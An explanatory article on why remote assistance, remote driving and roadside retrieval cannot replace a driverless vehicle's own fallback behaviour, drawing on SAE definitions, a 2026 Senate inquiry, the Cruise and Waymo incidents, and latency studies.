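# Why remote and roadside help cannot replace a driverless vehicle's own safe behaviour

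## What remote and roadside help are, and what the vehicle must do itself

Driverless taxis and lorries now carry passengers and freight on American public roads. Sometimes the driving software cannot handle a situation, such as a lorry parked across the lane or a road crew that has closed half the street, and sometimes a part of the vehicle breaks. Someone in a distant office can then look through the vehicle's cameras and send advice. At a few companies, that person can also move the vehicle slowly by remote command. If remote help cannot get the vehicle moving, a technician goes out to fetch it.

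Operators and their critics disagree about whether remote and roadside help can replace the vehicle's own ability to stay safe. Much of the disagreement depends on what the vehicle can do alone, which engineers describe in fairly exact terms.

### What the vehicle does alone

The vocabulary comes mostly from SAE International, a professional body that writes standards for the vehicle industry. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a typical human could drive). An *automated driving system*, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together can do all the driving on a sustained basis. Driving here includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, recognising what is on it and responding, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not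 choosing where to go or when to leave. Below Level 5, every ADS has an *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions its makers designed it for. One of SAE's examples is a lorry that hauls parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, on specified roads and only by day.

*Fallback* is the response when the ADS fails or the vehicle is about to leave its ODD. A Level 3 ADS may hand over to a person, who must be ready to drive, and J3016 allows that person to be outside the vehicle. A Level 4 ADS must be able to bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition* by itself. This is a stable, stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Operators call the movement that gets the vehicle there a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, though J3016 has no entry for that term.

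A minimal risk condition can be less reassuring than it sounds. The vehicle might pull onto the shoulder or return to the depot, but stopping in its current lane also qualifies. Which of these it can do depends on what broke and where. To reach any of them, the ADS must still be working after the fault, perhaps on a backup computer or power supply. It can't do so after a *common-cause failure*, a single event that disables both normal operation and its backup. For such cases, some vehicles have a simpler function that stops them wherever they are. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy and treats it as separate from the levels of driving automation.

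The word "must" also needs care, because J3016 contains definitions and no requirements. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the ADS to do, and SAE concedes that no complete set of tests could confirm the assignment. If an ADS occasionally relies on a remote person to carry out the fallback, SAE classes it as Level 3 but warns against concluding that it is unsafe. A company that calls its vehicle Level 4 is therefore stating what it meant to build, and separate evidence is needed to show how reliably the vehicle gets itself to a sensible stop.

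### Advice, remote driving and retrieval

*Remote assistance* is information or advice that a distant person gives to an ADS while the ADS continues to drive. For example, if a taxi stops behind a parked lorry, the person can draw a path around the lorry, which the ADS follows if it finds the way clear. *Remote driving* is steering, braking or accelerating a vehicle from a distance in real time. For example, a remote driver can move a taxi that has stopped in a traffic lane to the kerb at walking pace. Under J3016, a remote driver, unlike a remote assistant, has the authority to overrule the ADS.

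*Teleoperation* is the umbrella term for both. SAE avoids the word because writers use it inconsistently. Several operators use it to mean only remote driving, so a company that denies using teleoperation may still have a team giving remote advice. Job titles also vary (Zoox has tacticians, Aurora has specialists, Tesla has operators), and *remote agent* covers them all. *Roadside retrieval* means sending someone to the vehicle to drive, tow or restart it. For example, a technician might get into a stranded taxi and drive it away.

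SAE added definitions of remote assistance and remote driving to J3016 only in 2021. In an interview that year, SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the interviewer thought both were "a bit over the horizon", but the interviewee replied that they were among the more important changes in the new edition. The definitions' wording may change again, since ISO has marked J3016's international counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), for revision.

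In practice, the line between advice and driving is less clear than the definitions suggest. In one of SAE International's examples of remote assistance, a vehicle stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees on camera that the object is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. The ADS does all the steering and braking, but SAE lists recognising and classifying objects among the subtasks of driving, and here the person made the classification that allowed the vehicle to proceed.

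### One ordinary request

The fullest public account of this work comes from seven companies that answered a US senator's questions in early 2026. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, compared its remote agent to the dispatcher who advises a human lorry driver (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). The other companies' letters describe most of the steps involved.

Suppose a driverless taxi comes up behind the parked lorry. Its ADS cannot determine whether the lorry is about to move, so it stops the taxi and sends the operations centre a request containing camera video and a question. At Motional, the request also includes a plan the ADS has already worked out, which the agent can approve, as Samuel Wempe explained for the company. Software then passes the request to an available agent. Waymo's software picks one with a certificate for that type of request, ranging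 from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. Tesla's agents watch a queue of requests and cannot connect to a vehicle of their own choosing.

The agent looks at the scene through a tool such as Zoox's, which shows what the ADS detects by sight and sound and what it plans to do next. The agent then approves the plan or proposes another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past the blockage. *Latency* is the delay before an event at the vehicle appears on the agent's screen, or before the agent's command takes effect. The companies that gave typical figures put it at a fraction of a second. Reading the scene and typing in an answer take longer. At Waymo the whole exchange averages "a matter of seconds", according to Ryan McNamara, its head of global operations.

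The ADS then checks the suggestion against current road conditions. McNamara cited a filmed case in which the ADS waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road had cleared, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed merging again, and the car drove on. After giving help, the agent returns to the pool and takes the next request from any vehicle.

Waymo's ADS also sends a request when it could confidently continue by itself, and McNamara wrote that in the vast majority of cases it settles the question before the agent has answered. Sometimes no answer arrives, because every agent is busy or because of a *connection loss*, a break or degradation of the radio link that leaves the agent unable to help. According to Interiano, an Aurora lorry should then carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. If a Motional agent cannot solve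 the problem from Las Vegas, the taxi stays where it has stopped and the company may send field staff.

### How operators arranged it in 2026

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent his letters on 3 February 2026 to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked 14 questions, including what agents may do, how often they step in, where they work, what licences they hold and how long they take to answer. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed that some of its agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. The inquiry ended at the end of March with a short report from Markey's office, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which mainly criticised the companies for secrecy because none would disclose how often its agents step in.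 Waymo was the only company with agents abroad.

Markey, a Democrat, asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, to investigate, and said he was working on legislation. Buddy Carter, a House Republican, had separately asked the Transportation Department to look into Waymo's agents in the Philippines (Reuters, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026).

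Waymo gave the most numbers. In *Advice, not control* (2026), it reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles. Waymo also reported over 400,000 rides and four million miles a week, which is roughly 34 rides and 340 miles for every hour an agent spends on duty. Agents could hardly watch that many cars continuously, and Waymo says they do not try to. Some of the 70 belong to its Event Response Team, a US-based group that deals with collisions, police and towing, so presumably fewer are free for ordinary requests.

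The ratio of one agent for 43 vehicles dates from February and may have changed since. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported that the fleet had 4,000 vehicles in October and was planned to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027. At the February ratio, 20,000 vehicles would need about 470 agents on duty. McNamara expected requests per mile to keep falling and staffing to change accordingly, but he withheld the request rate.

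Waymo's rule is that remote staff may only advise the car. McNamara wrote that the company has never used remote driving, but described one tool that comes close to it. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, an Event Response agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

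Tesla lets its agents do more. They can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and reboot its systems, and as a last resort they can drive it. Karen Steakley, a policy director at Tesla, wrote in a letter that an agent can take over only at 2 mph or less (elsewhere in the letter, only from a standstill) and can then drive at no more than 10 mph. She also described Tesla's agents as responsible for "ensuring safe trip progression" once the ADS has asked for help, which gives them a larger role in safety than the other companies' letters give theirs.

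The remaining five companies rule out remote driving. Aurora's agents, in Texas and Pittsburgh, only advise. Nuro's agents, also in the United States, give what the company calls limited, structured input. Zoox's tacticians assess scenes and suggest paths from several American centres. May Mobility's small team in Ann Arbor approves or suggests choices that may take a vehicle "outside of its pre-approved driving behavior". The team's approval can therefore widen what the ADS will do, although the ADS must still validate the choice.

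Motional offered one of the few figures on what agents deal with. In 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles; by early 2026 about 6% did. Wempe credited better lane changing and avoidance. That may well be right, but he did not give the total number of interactions, so these percentages cannot show whether the vehicles need less help overall.

### What operators and critics disagree about

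Operators argue that remote and roadside help exists to continue trips, and that the vehicle remains responsible for safety throughout. SAE International's definition partly supports them, giving the purpose of remote assistance as "to facilitate trip continuation". Interiano made the most testable version of the claim, which is that Aurora has a safety requirement that the lorry's safety should not be affected if an agent fails to respond, for whatever reason. Motional calls its agents a support and expressly not a failsafe. If all this is true, an unanswered request leads only to delay and perhaps a missed appointment.

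The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey drew the opposite conclusion from the same arrangements. Several companies' vehicles pull over when they cannot reach an agent in time, and the office took this as a sign that they rely on the agent to get through a dangerous or uncertain situation. This alone does not show that the vehicles depend on agents for safety, because a vehicle that can always stop safely without help needs people to continue its trip, not to stay safe.

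The critics' argument also assumes that the stop is not always safe, and two operators have come close to conceding this. Waymo built its 2 mph prompt for a car that has stopped in a lane of a fast road. Steakley wrote that Tesla's remote driving is meant to move a car that "may be in a compromising position" without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla representative. Neither company would need such a tool if every stop the vehicle made on its own were good enough.

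The ADS can also accept wrong advice. All seven companies assured Markey that the ADS would ignore dangerous suggestions. In response, his office cited a federal investigation in which a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after an agent gave the car wrong information. The ADS could have rejected the advice but followed it. By SAE's definition, remote assistance begins when the ADS meets "a situation it cannot manage", yet the operators rely on that same ADS to judge the advice. This should work well for some errors, because software that cannot make sense of a road closure can still detect a cyclist in the proposed path. It is likely to work less well when the agent is wrong about what the ADS could not work out.

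## Help comes only if the vehicle notices that it needs it

Remote assistance is normally event-driven, which means no agent is watching the vehicle until something on board triggers a request. The ADS therefore has to detect its own uncertainty or failure before any person can help.

Some failures are fairly easy to detect, because a dead computer or a badly calibrated camera leaves signs that another component can check. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, sorted such faults into five "degraded states". According to investigation reports that Cruise (2024) released after a serious crash, the mildest could wait until the end of the day's shift, and the worst made the car stop quickly in its lane. An ADS has a much harder time detecting that it has misread the road, because every component may be working as designed and it has little to check its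 reading against except the sensors and software that produced it.

A vehicle may or may not need help, and it may or may not ask, which gives four outcomes:

| | The ADS asks | The ADS does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle needs help | An agent can advise, if one answers in time | The vehicle carries on with a wrong plan, and no agent knows |
| The vehicle does not need help | An agent handles a needless request, and the vehicle may slow or stop | Ordinary driving |

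The dangerous case is a vehicle that needs help but does not request it. Suppose an ADS requests help whenever its confidence that the lane ahead is open falls below 90%. It calls an agent if it rates a closed lane as 60% likely to be open, but if it rates the same lane as 97% likely to be open, it drives in, and good agents and a fast radio link make no difference. Real triggers are surely more complicated than one number, but any trigger that depends on the ADS's own view of the road has this weakness, because the error that causes the wrong plan also causes the confidence in it. Any estimate of how much risk remote help removes has to count these missed requests as cases where it removes none.

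### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At 9.29 pm on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing 5th Street in San Francisco against the signal. She had passed in front of an empty Cruise taxi and stopped in the next lane, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph. The impact threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked a quarter of a second before it hit her, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. The Nissan's driver fled.

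Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate the technical causes of the crash. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to it, so a monitor that checked only for such faults would not have detected a problem.

The ADS detected a collision but misidentified where the car had been hit. It inferred the point of contact from the positions of objects it had been tracking just before the impact. By then the woman was so close that the car's lidar (laser) sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the ADS classified the impact as a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but for a side collision the ADS was designed to pull over to the outermost lane.

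The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the ADS did not accept the spot as a place to stop. About a twentieth of a second after coming to rest, the taxi set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The software needed data on where she was. Recognising her as a person would not have changed the outcome, according to Exponent, because the software already treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian when it chose a response to a collision.

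The taxi eventually stopped because of a much cruder signal, a mismatch in its wheel speeds. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, a front wheel spun, and the speed of the left rear wheel diverged from the others. The mismatch put the car into a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact, and it came to its final stop at 8.8 seconds. Without the mismatch, it could have continued for up to 100 feet while searching for a place to pull over.

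In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines in the two reports. Cruise's remote staff, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car's cameras and microphones within five seconds of the impact. The car had started moving again at 1.83 seconds. One remote operator saw the woman land on the bonnet and heard the bumps, apparently on a slightly delayed feed, and another saw the car already pulling over. These details come from notes a Cruise employee took more than a week later. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either operator.

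Remote staff could not have prevented the dragging. Nobody can assess a scene in a twentieth of a second, and an agent who connected at the five-second mark had less than a second before the wheel-speed mismatch triggered a stop anyway. The car contacted remote staff promptly enough but did not wait for them, because the ADS had already classified the event and selected a response.

The crash also complicates the operators' argument that the vehicle remains responsible for safety, because the vehicle's own safety manoeuvre did the harm. Cruise had designed the pull-over to bring a car to a minimal risk condition away from traffic. Koopman had no doubt that it made the woman's injuries much worse, and Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. In its recall of 950 vehicles that November, recorded by the National Highway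 Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Cruise described the defect as pulling over "instead of remaining stationary".

Koopman recommended that a car stay still after a collision until the ADS has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone under the car, and said that a brief wait for remote assistance would be justified. This would probably have worked in San Francisco, since the remote operators could see and hear much of what the ADS had missed. But most of the protection would have come from the car staying still. If the connection had failed during the wait, the taxi would have blocked a lane with the woman trapped beneath it, but that would still have been better than dragging her.

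Even after the car had stopped, the remote staff helped less than they might have. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services; a bystander called them about two minutes after the crash. The remote staff reported a "minor collision", and Cruise first graded the event on that basis. Cruise's wider staff learned of the dragging at 3.45 the next morning, when an engineer worked it out from data held at the remote assistance centre.

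### A collision in which the car waited

In a less serious collision in Santa Monica, California, events happened in the order Koopman wanted. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is still investigating the collision, so the details are preliminary.

At about 8.30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph past a queue of cars near a primary school, where the limit was 25 mph. A nine-year-old pupil got out of the last car in the queue and ran into the road from behind a stopped SUV. The Waymo braked, hit her near its front right headlight and stopped almost immediately, still in its lane. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, then contacted 911 and later directed the car to move to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student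 Pedestrian* (2026).

The agent did not and could not take part in the braking, so whatever reduced the force of the impact was on the car. The NTSB has yet to determine whether the car should have been going more slowly past a school at drop-off time. Afterwards, the agent helped by calling for assistance, which nobody at Cruise seems to have done in San Francisco, and by getting the car to the kerb once the child was out of the road. This case was easier than the San Francisco one because the child got up and walked away, so it does not show what the car would have done with someone trapped underneath.

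### Closed freeway lanes

A collision is a definite event that sensors can register, but a closed lane may trigger nothing. In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes on freeways.

The first recall came in June. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which gives Waymo's account, lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars "did not recognize" ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the ADS may have failed to recognise the works, or may have given priority to avoiding some other hazard. In the second case, the ADS might have detected the cones and still confidently made the wrong choice.

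Waymo's remedy included new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when the ADS detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned works, and it enabled more remote assistance for cars that entered anyway. All its driverless cars had the software by 29 June, and freeway trips had already begun to resume.

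The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Long Beach Post, 2026) reports that three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. In another incident, a car came up behind a "traffic break" on Interstate 280, in which the highway patrol weaves across all the lanes with lights flashing to hold traffic back. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) describes how the car tried to drive past and went briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

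California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. The department found "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions, and an imminent hazard to the public, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway driving across the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that the company had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas.

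Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, which Waymo had fixed with new software before it filed the recall. The other concerns closed freeway lanes. In June, Waymo had relied partly on better detection and more remote help, but as of late November its only remedy for this second problem was to narrow the operational design domain (ODD) by keeping the cars off freeways.

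It is unclear whether any of these cars requested help. The June filing gives the dates and places of the entries but mentions no requests. If the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs, the signs are unlikely to have prompted a request. The Bay Area entries in May are harder to interpret. The Washington Times (2026) quoted a passenger, Elliot Slade, who said that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. That might reflect uncertainty in the software, but a car can drive erratically without sending a request. The DMV's statements about November, as Paoletto reported them, cover where the cars went but not whether they contacted anyone. Waymo presumably has records of requests and replies, which would settle the question.

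The June remedy may have prevented many other entries into construction zones, but the autumn incidents show its limits. A car that is meant to slow down for a possible construction zone must first detect it. Extra remote assistance after a car has entered the works also depends on the car detecting them, unless something other than the ADS alerts the agent.

A car that detects a hazard may still not respond safely. A separate Waymo recall in May concerned flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a possibly impassable flooded lane. An agent's advice might have helped, but only if it arrived before the car reached the water.

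### Asking more often

Operators can reply that software gets better at detecting its own uncertainty and that a company can set its vehicles to request help sooner. Waymo's cars already request help in some situations that they could handle alone. A lower threshold for requests should catch more of the cases in which the ADS detects some uncertainty.

It will do less about confident mistakes. Triggers that do not depend on how the ADS reads the scene are more promising for those. An operator could require every car to stay still after a collision until a person has looked. It could also compare each car's route with a list of planned road closures and alert an agent when the two conflict; some of Waymo's June changes may have worked this way. Cruise's wheel-speed check was a trigger of this kind, though it acted too late. Such rules cover only problems that someone anticipated, so a list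 of planned closures will not include a traffic break that the police have just begun.

More triggers also mean more false alarms. Waymo reported in February that its cars were driving four million miles a week. At that rate, they would have driven about 23 million miles between 1 October and 9 November, or roughly two million for each of the 11 closed-lane incidents. This estimate is very rough because the fleet has grown since February and only some of its miles are on freeways. If a more sensitive trigger had caught all 11 incidents but also caused one needless request every 1,000 miles, agents would have handled about 2,000 needless requests for each real one.

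Agents might be able to handle the average workload. One extra request every 1,000 miles comes to 4,000 a week, or about one every three hours for each of Waymo's 70 agents on duty. Requests would cluster, though, when many cars met the same closure. Staying alert to the one request in 2,000 that mattered would be harder than handling the average workload.

The vehicles would also slow or stop more often while they waited, and on a freeway an unexpected stop is itself a hazard. In cities, a stop blocks traffic, which had made Cruise unpopular before the crash. Koopman thought this criticism might help explain why Cruise designed its cars to clear the lane so quickly after a collision.

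## How delay limits what a remote person can do

Once a vehicle has asked for help, the agent sees the road as it was a moment earlier, needs time to work out what is going on, and then gives an answer that takes effect a moment later. Each delay is short, but a moving vehicle keeps travelling during all of them.

### Where the time goes

Suppose an agent is driving a car remotely and a pedestrian steps into the road. The car's camera captures the scene, a computer compresses the video, and a radio link (the *uplink*) carries it from the car. Equipment at the agent's desk decodes the video and displays it. The agent notices the pedestrian, decides what to do and moves the controls. The command travels back to the car over the *downlink*. A computer in the car converts it into instructions for the brakes or steering, which then move.

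*End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2026) reports how long the mechanical and electronic parts of this loop took on a research car in Luxembourg. The researchers put motion sensors on the steering wheels at the desk and in the car, a small light in front of the car's camera, and a light detector on the agent's screen. Over a commercial 5G network, the loop took about half a second, not counting the agent's thinking time.

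| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| Camera captures the scene | about 120 ms (estimated) |
| Car's computer prepares and compresses the video | 39 ms |
| Uplink | 15 ms |
| Decoding at the desk | 10 ms |
| Display | 8 ms |
| *The agent perceives and decides* | *not included* |
| Desk equipment registers the wheel movement | 5 ms |
| Computers at both ends process the command | 20 ms |
| Downlink | 10 ms |
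| Car's steering responds | about 270 ms (estimated) |

The radio network accounted for only about 25 ms of the total delay, while the camera and the steering together took nearly 400 ms. Those two figures are rough, because the researchers got them by subtracting everything they could measure from the total. A car built for remote driving would probably have a quicker camera and quicker steering than this converted one. A better network would hardly have helped here, since 4G was less than 20 ms slower than 5G. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) also points out that network latency alone understates the age of the video on the agent's screen.

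The car was also standing still in a car park, which is about as easy as conditions get for a radio link.

### Medians and bad spells

*One-way latency* is the delay from vehicle to agent or from agent to vehicle. *Round-trip latency* is the sum of the two. Round-trip latency matters most in remote driving, because the agent sees the effect of a steering movement only after the command has reached the vehicle and the video has returned. *Jitter* is the variation in delay from moment to moment, and the *worst case* is the longest delay the system must handle.

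Companies usually quote the median delay, which doesn't show how late the slower half of messages arrive. If one message in 50 took four seconds and the rest took 100 ms, the median would still be 100 ms.

For *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) drove loops of four to six kilometres around Minneapolis while sending camera video over 5G. With raw video from one front camera, the median network delay was 73.5 ms, but 8.7% of frames took more than half a second. Compression greatly reduced these delays, and with one modern video format, fewer than 0.5% of frames missed the industry's target of 100 ms from camera to decoded picture. But an agent who has to change lanes or turn also needs side views, and when the researchers merged video from three cameras, between 4% and 13% of frames missed the target, depending on the streaming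 software.

Late frames also cluster. When the signal weakened, new frames queued behind old ones, and the delay could climb from 0.1 seconds to 4 seconds and stay high for more than 30 seconds. This often happened as the car switched between base stations, sometimes back and forth while turning a corner. If 0.5% of frames are late, an agent may barely notice when they are evenly spread, but if they all arrive together, the agent may be steering by a picture that is seconds old for 18 seconds straight in every hour.

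A stationary car avoids most of these switches, so its link should be steadier than a moving car's.

### Stopping distance

The distance a car travels between a hazard appearing and the car coming to rest is

$$d = v(t_{\text{link}} + t_{\text{human}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *v* is the car's speed, *t*<sub>link</sub> is the total delay in the link and equipment, *t*<sub>human</sub> is the agent's reaction time and *a* is the deceleration under braking. The first term is the distance covered before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. The table assumes a link delay of 300 ms, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

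| Speed | Link delay | Reaction | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1 m | 7 m | 1 m | 9 m |
| 30 mph | 4 m | 20 m | 13 m | 37 m |
| 65 mph | 9 m | 44 m | 60 m | 113 m |

At 30 mph the car has gone about 24 m before it starts to brake, and at 65 mph about 52 m.

A reaction time of 1.5 seconds is a cautious allowance for someone who is not expecting trouble. In *Braking Distance and Reaction Time Unchanged Across Hand-Use Conditions in Healthy Volunteers*, 33 people doing a simple braking test had a median reaction time of about 0.7 seconds. With that reaction time, the distance travelled before braking falls to 13 m at 30 mph and 29 m at 65 mph. Most of the delay is therefore the person's reaction time. Cutting the link delay from 300 ms to 100 ms would save less than 3 m at 30 mph.

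A driver in the car also needs time to react, so the remote agent's only added disadvantage is the few metres the vehicle travels during the link delay. For a driverless vehicle, however, the agent should be compared with the vehicle's own ADS, which doesn't have to wait for the link or for a person to react. The formula also favours the agent, because it assumes they are already watching the right part of the screen with both hands on the controls.

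### What the companies reported

Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven companies for their average and worst-case latency. His office published the one-way figures it received, some of which came from follow-up correspondence.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms (US agents), 250 ms (agents abroad) | none published |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
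| Nuro | 200 ms | none published |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to agent, 80 ms back | none published |
| Zoox | none published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | none given | none given |
| Tesla | none given | none given |

May Mobility's worst-case delay is about four times its usual delay, so the typical figures from the other companies may leave out much longer delays. Latency matters most for Tesla, the only one of the seven companies whose agents may drive a car remotely, but it gave no figure.

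Motional's two figures differ so much because video contains far more data than a command. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports a similar gap on a 4G network, with delays of about 100 ms to the vehicle and 300 ms back.

The companies' figures are hard to compare because it is unclear when each company starts and stops measuring. McNamara defined Waymo's latency as the time needed to transmit a piece of information, excluding the time to assign, review and answer a request. If it also excludes camera and display delays, the picture a US agent sees is more than 150 ms old.

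McNamara also argued that physical distance matters much less than network distance, because Waymo's American centres, in Arizona and Michigan, are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office replied that Waymo's own overseas figure is 100 ms, or two-thirds, higher. Both have a point. Light in optical fibre covers roughly 200 km per millisecond, so crossing the about 11,000 km from California to the Philippines takes at least 55 ms, and no network can remove that part of the difference. The equivalent delay between Arizona and Michigan is under 15 ms. The effect of the extra 100 ms depends on what the agent is doing.

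### Driving with added delay

Markey's office wrote that a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. It cited *Teleoperation: the holy grail to solve problems of automated driving?*, a frequently referenced 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025) report in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* that performance in that study declined gradually as the delay grew, with larger steering movements and sharper acceleration in some tasks, but that the decline was statistically significant only at the longer delays.

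Newer experiments have tested shorter delays. In *Effects of simulated time delay on teleoperators' performance in inter-urban conditions*, Musicant, Botzer and Shoval had 72 people in a simulator follow another vehicle round a curve, respond when it braked suddenly and then drive on a highway. Hard steering became more common when the delay rose from 50 to 150 ms, but overall performance got significantly worse only at 250 ms.

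Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman then tested 29 students in city driving, where they dealt with pedestrians, traffic lights, overtaking and gaps in traffic. Raising the delay from 50 to 150 ms made no significant difference to how long the tasks took, how hard the students braked or how demanding they found the driving. The researchers concluded that people tolerate delays typical of 4G and 5G networks.

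The crash counts are a reason for more caution. Nobody crashed with a 50 ms delay, but three people crashed at 150 ms, and another three at 150 ms with a visual aid. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of 29 people could easily miss a real increase in something as rare as a crash.

The 150 ms in this experiment was the delay for the whole loop. Waymo's 150 ms is one-way, so a message there and back takes about 300 ms, and the research car in Luxembourg needed about 500 ms. Musicant and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Brudnak in which a 500 ms delay made people drive 30% more slowly and stray about two and a half times as far from their path.

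Delay makes steering harder because each correction responds to where the car was a moment earlier. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) had a software controller try to keep a simulated car in its lane at 30 km/h using delayed video. The controller overshot, then corrected too far the other way. It finished every run with no added delay, half with 150 ms added to the video, and 37% with 225 ms. Delaying the commands by 100 ms as well cut that 37% to 10%. These thresholds probably don't carry over to people, who can slow down or learn to steer early, and the controller was not very accurate even without added delay.

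People find it harder to adapt to a delay that keeps changing. Kamtam, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, cite an estimate that drivers can adapt to a constant delay below 300 ms, struggle between 300 and 500 ms even at low speed, and can do almost nothing useful above 700 ms. They consider long, variable delays a worse problem. During the bad spells in Minneapolis, the delays were both long and variable.

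### Understanding the scene

The participants in these experiments were already driving when a hazard appeared, but a real agent may have been looking at a different car in another city a few seconds earlier.

The agent lacks what researchers call *situation awareness*. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) uses a standard model with three levels: perceiving what is in the scene, understanding what it means for the task, and predicting what will happen next. For example, an agent has to see a pedestrian, realise that the pedestrian is crossing the vehicle's lane, and judge when the lane will be clear. Video makes even perception harder, and in earlier research, remote observers were poor at orienting themselves and identifying objects.

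Good measurements of how long a remote agent takes to respond are hard to find. Most of the timing research concerns people in the driver's seat of a partly automated car, and it tends to stop measuring before the driver is fully aware of the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as ending at the driver's first conscious input. According to *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (2021), drivers who have taken control still need more time to perceive everything relevant. A remote agent, who has not been in the car, probably needs longer.

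McNamara says a complete Waymo exchange takes a "matter of seconds", which is the most useful figure available. If an exchange takes five seconds, a car travels 67 m at 30 mph, or 145 m at 65 mph, before the advice arrives. By comparison, increasing a delay from 150 to 250 ms adds only about 3 m at 65 mph.

This is why remote driving normally begins from a standstill. Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described a sequence in which the vehicle starts a minimal risk manoeuvre as it calls for help, and the agent connects and assesses the scene but takes over only once the vehicle has reached a safe state. The vehicle therefore handles the urgent part alone, which fits the operators' account of what remote help is for. It also means an agent cannot make up for a vehicle that cannot stop safely.

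### When advice goes stale

In remote driving, delay is part of the control loop, so every steering or braking correction is late. In remote assistance, the ADS keeps control and can brake for a pedestrian without asking anyone, but delay makes the remote agent's advice stale. Advice that was right for the scene the agent saw may be wrong for the scene the vehicle is in now.

Markey's office acknowledged that no research or federal standard has established how much latency makes remote assistance dangerous. Its concern about the extra 100 ms of latency for Waymo's agents abroad seems misplaced for remote assistance. A cyclist at 15 mph moves less than a metre in 100 ms, but more than 30 m in the five seconds an agent might take to answer.

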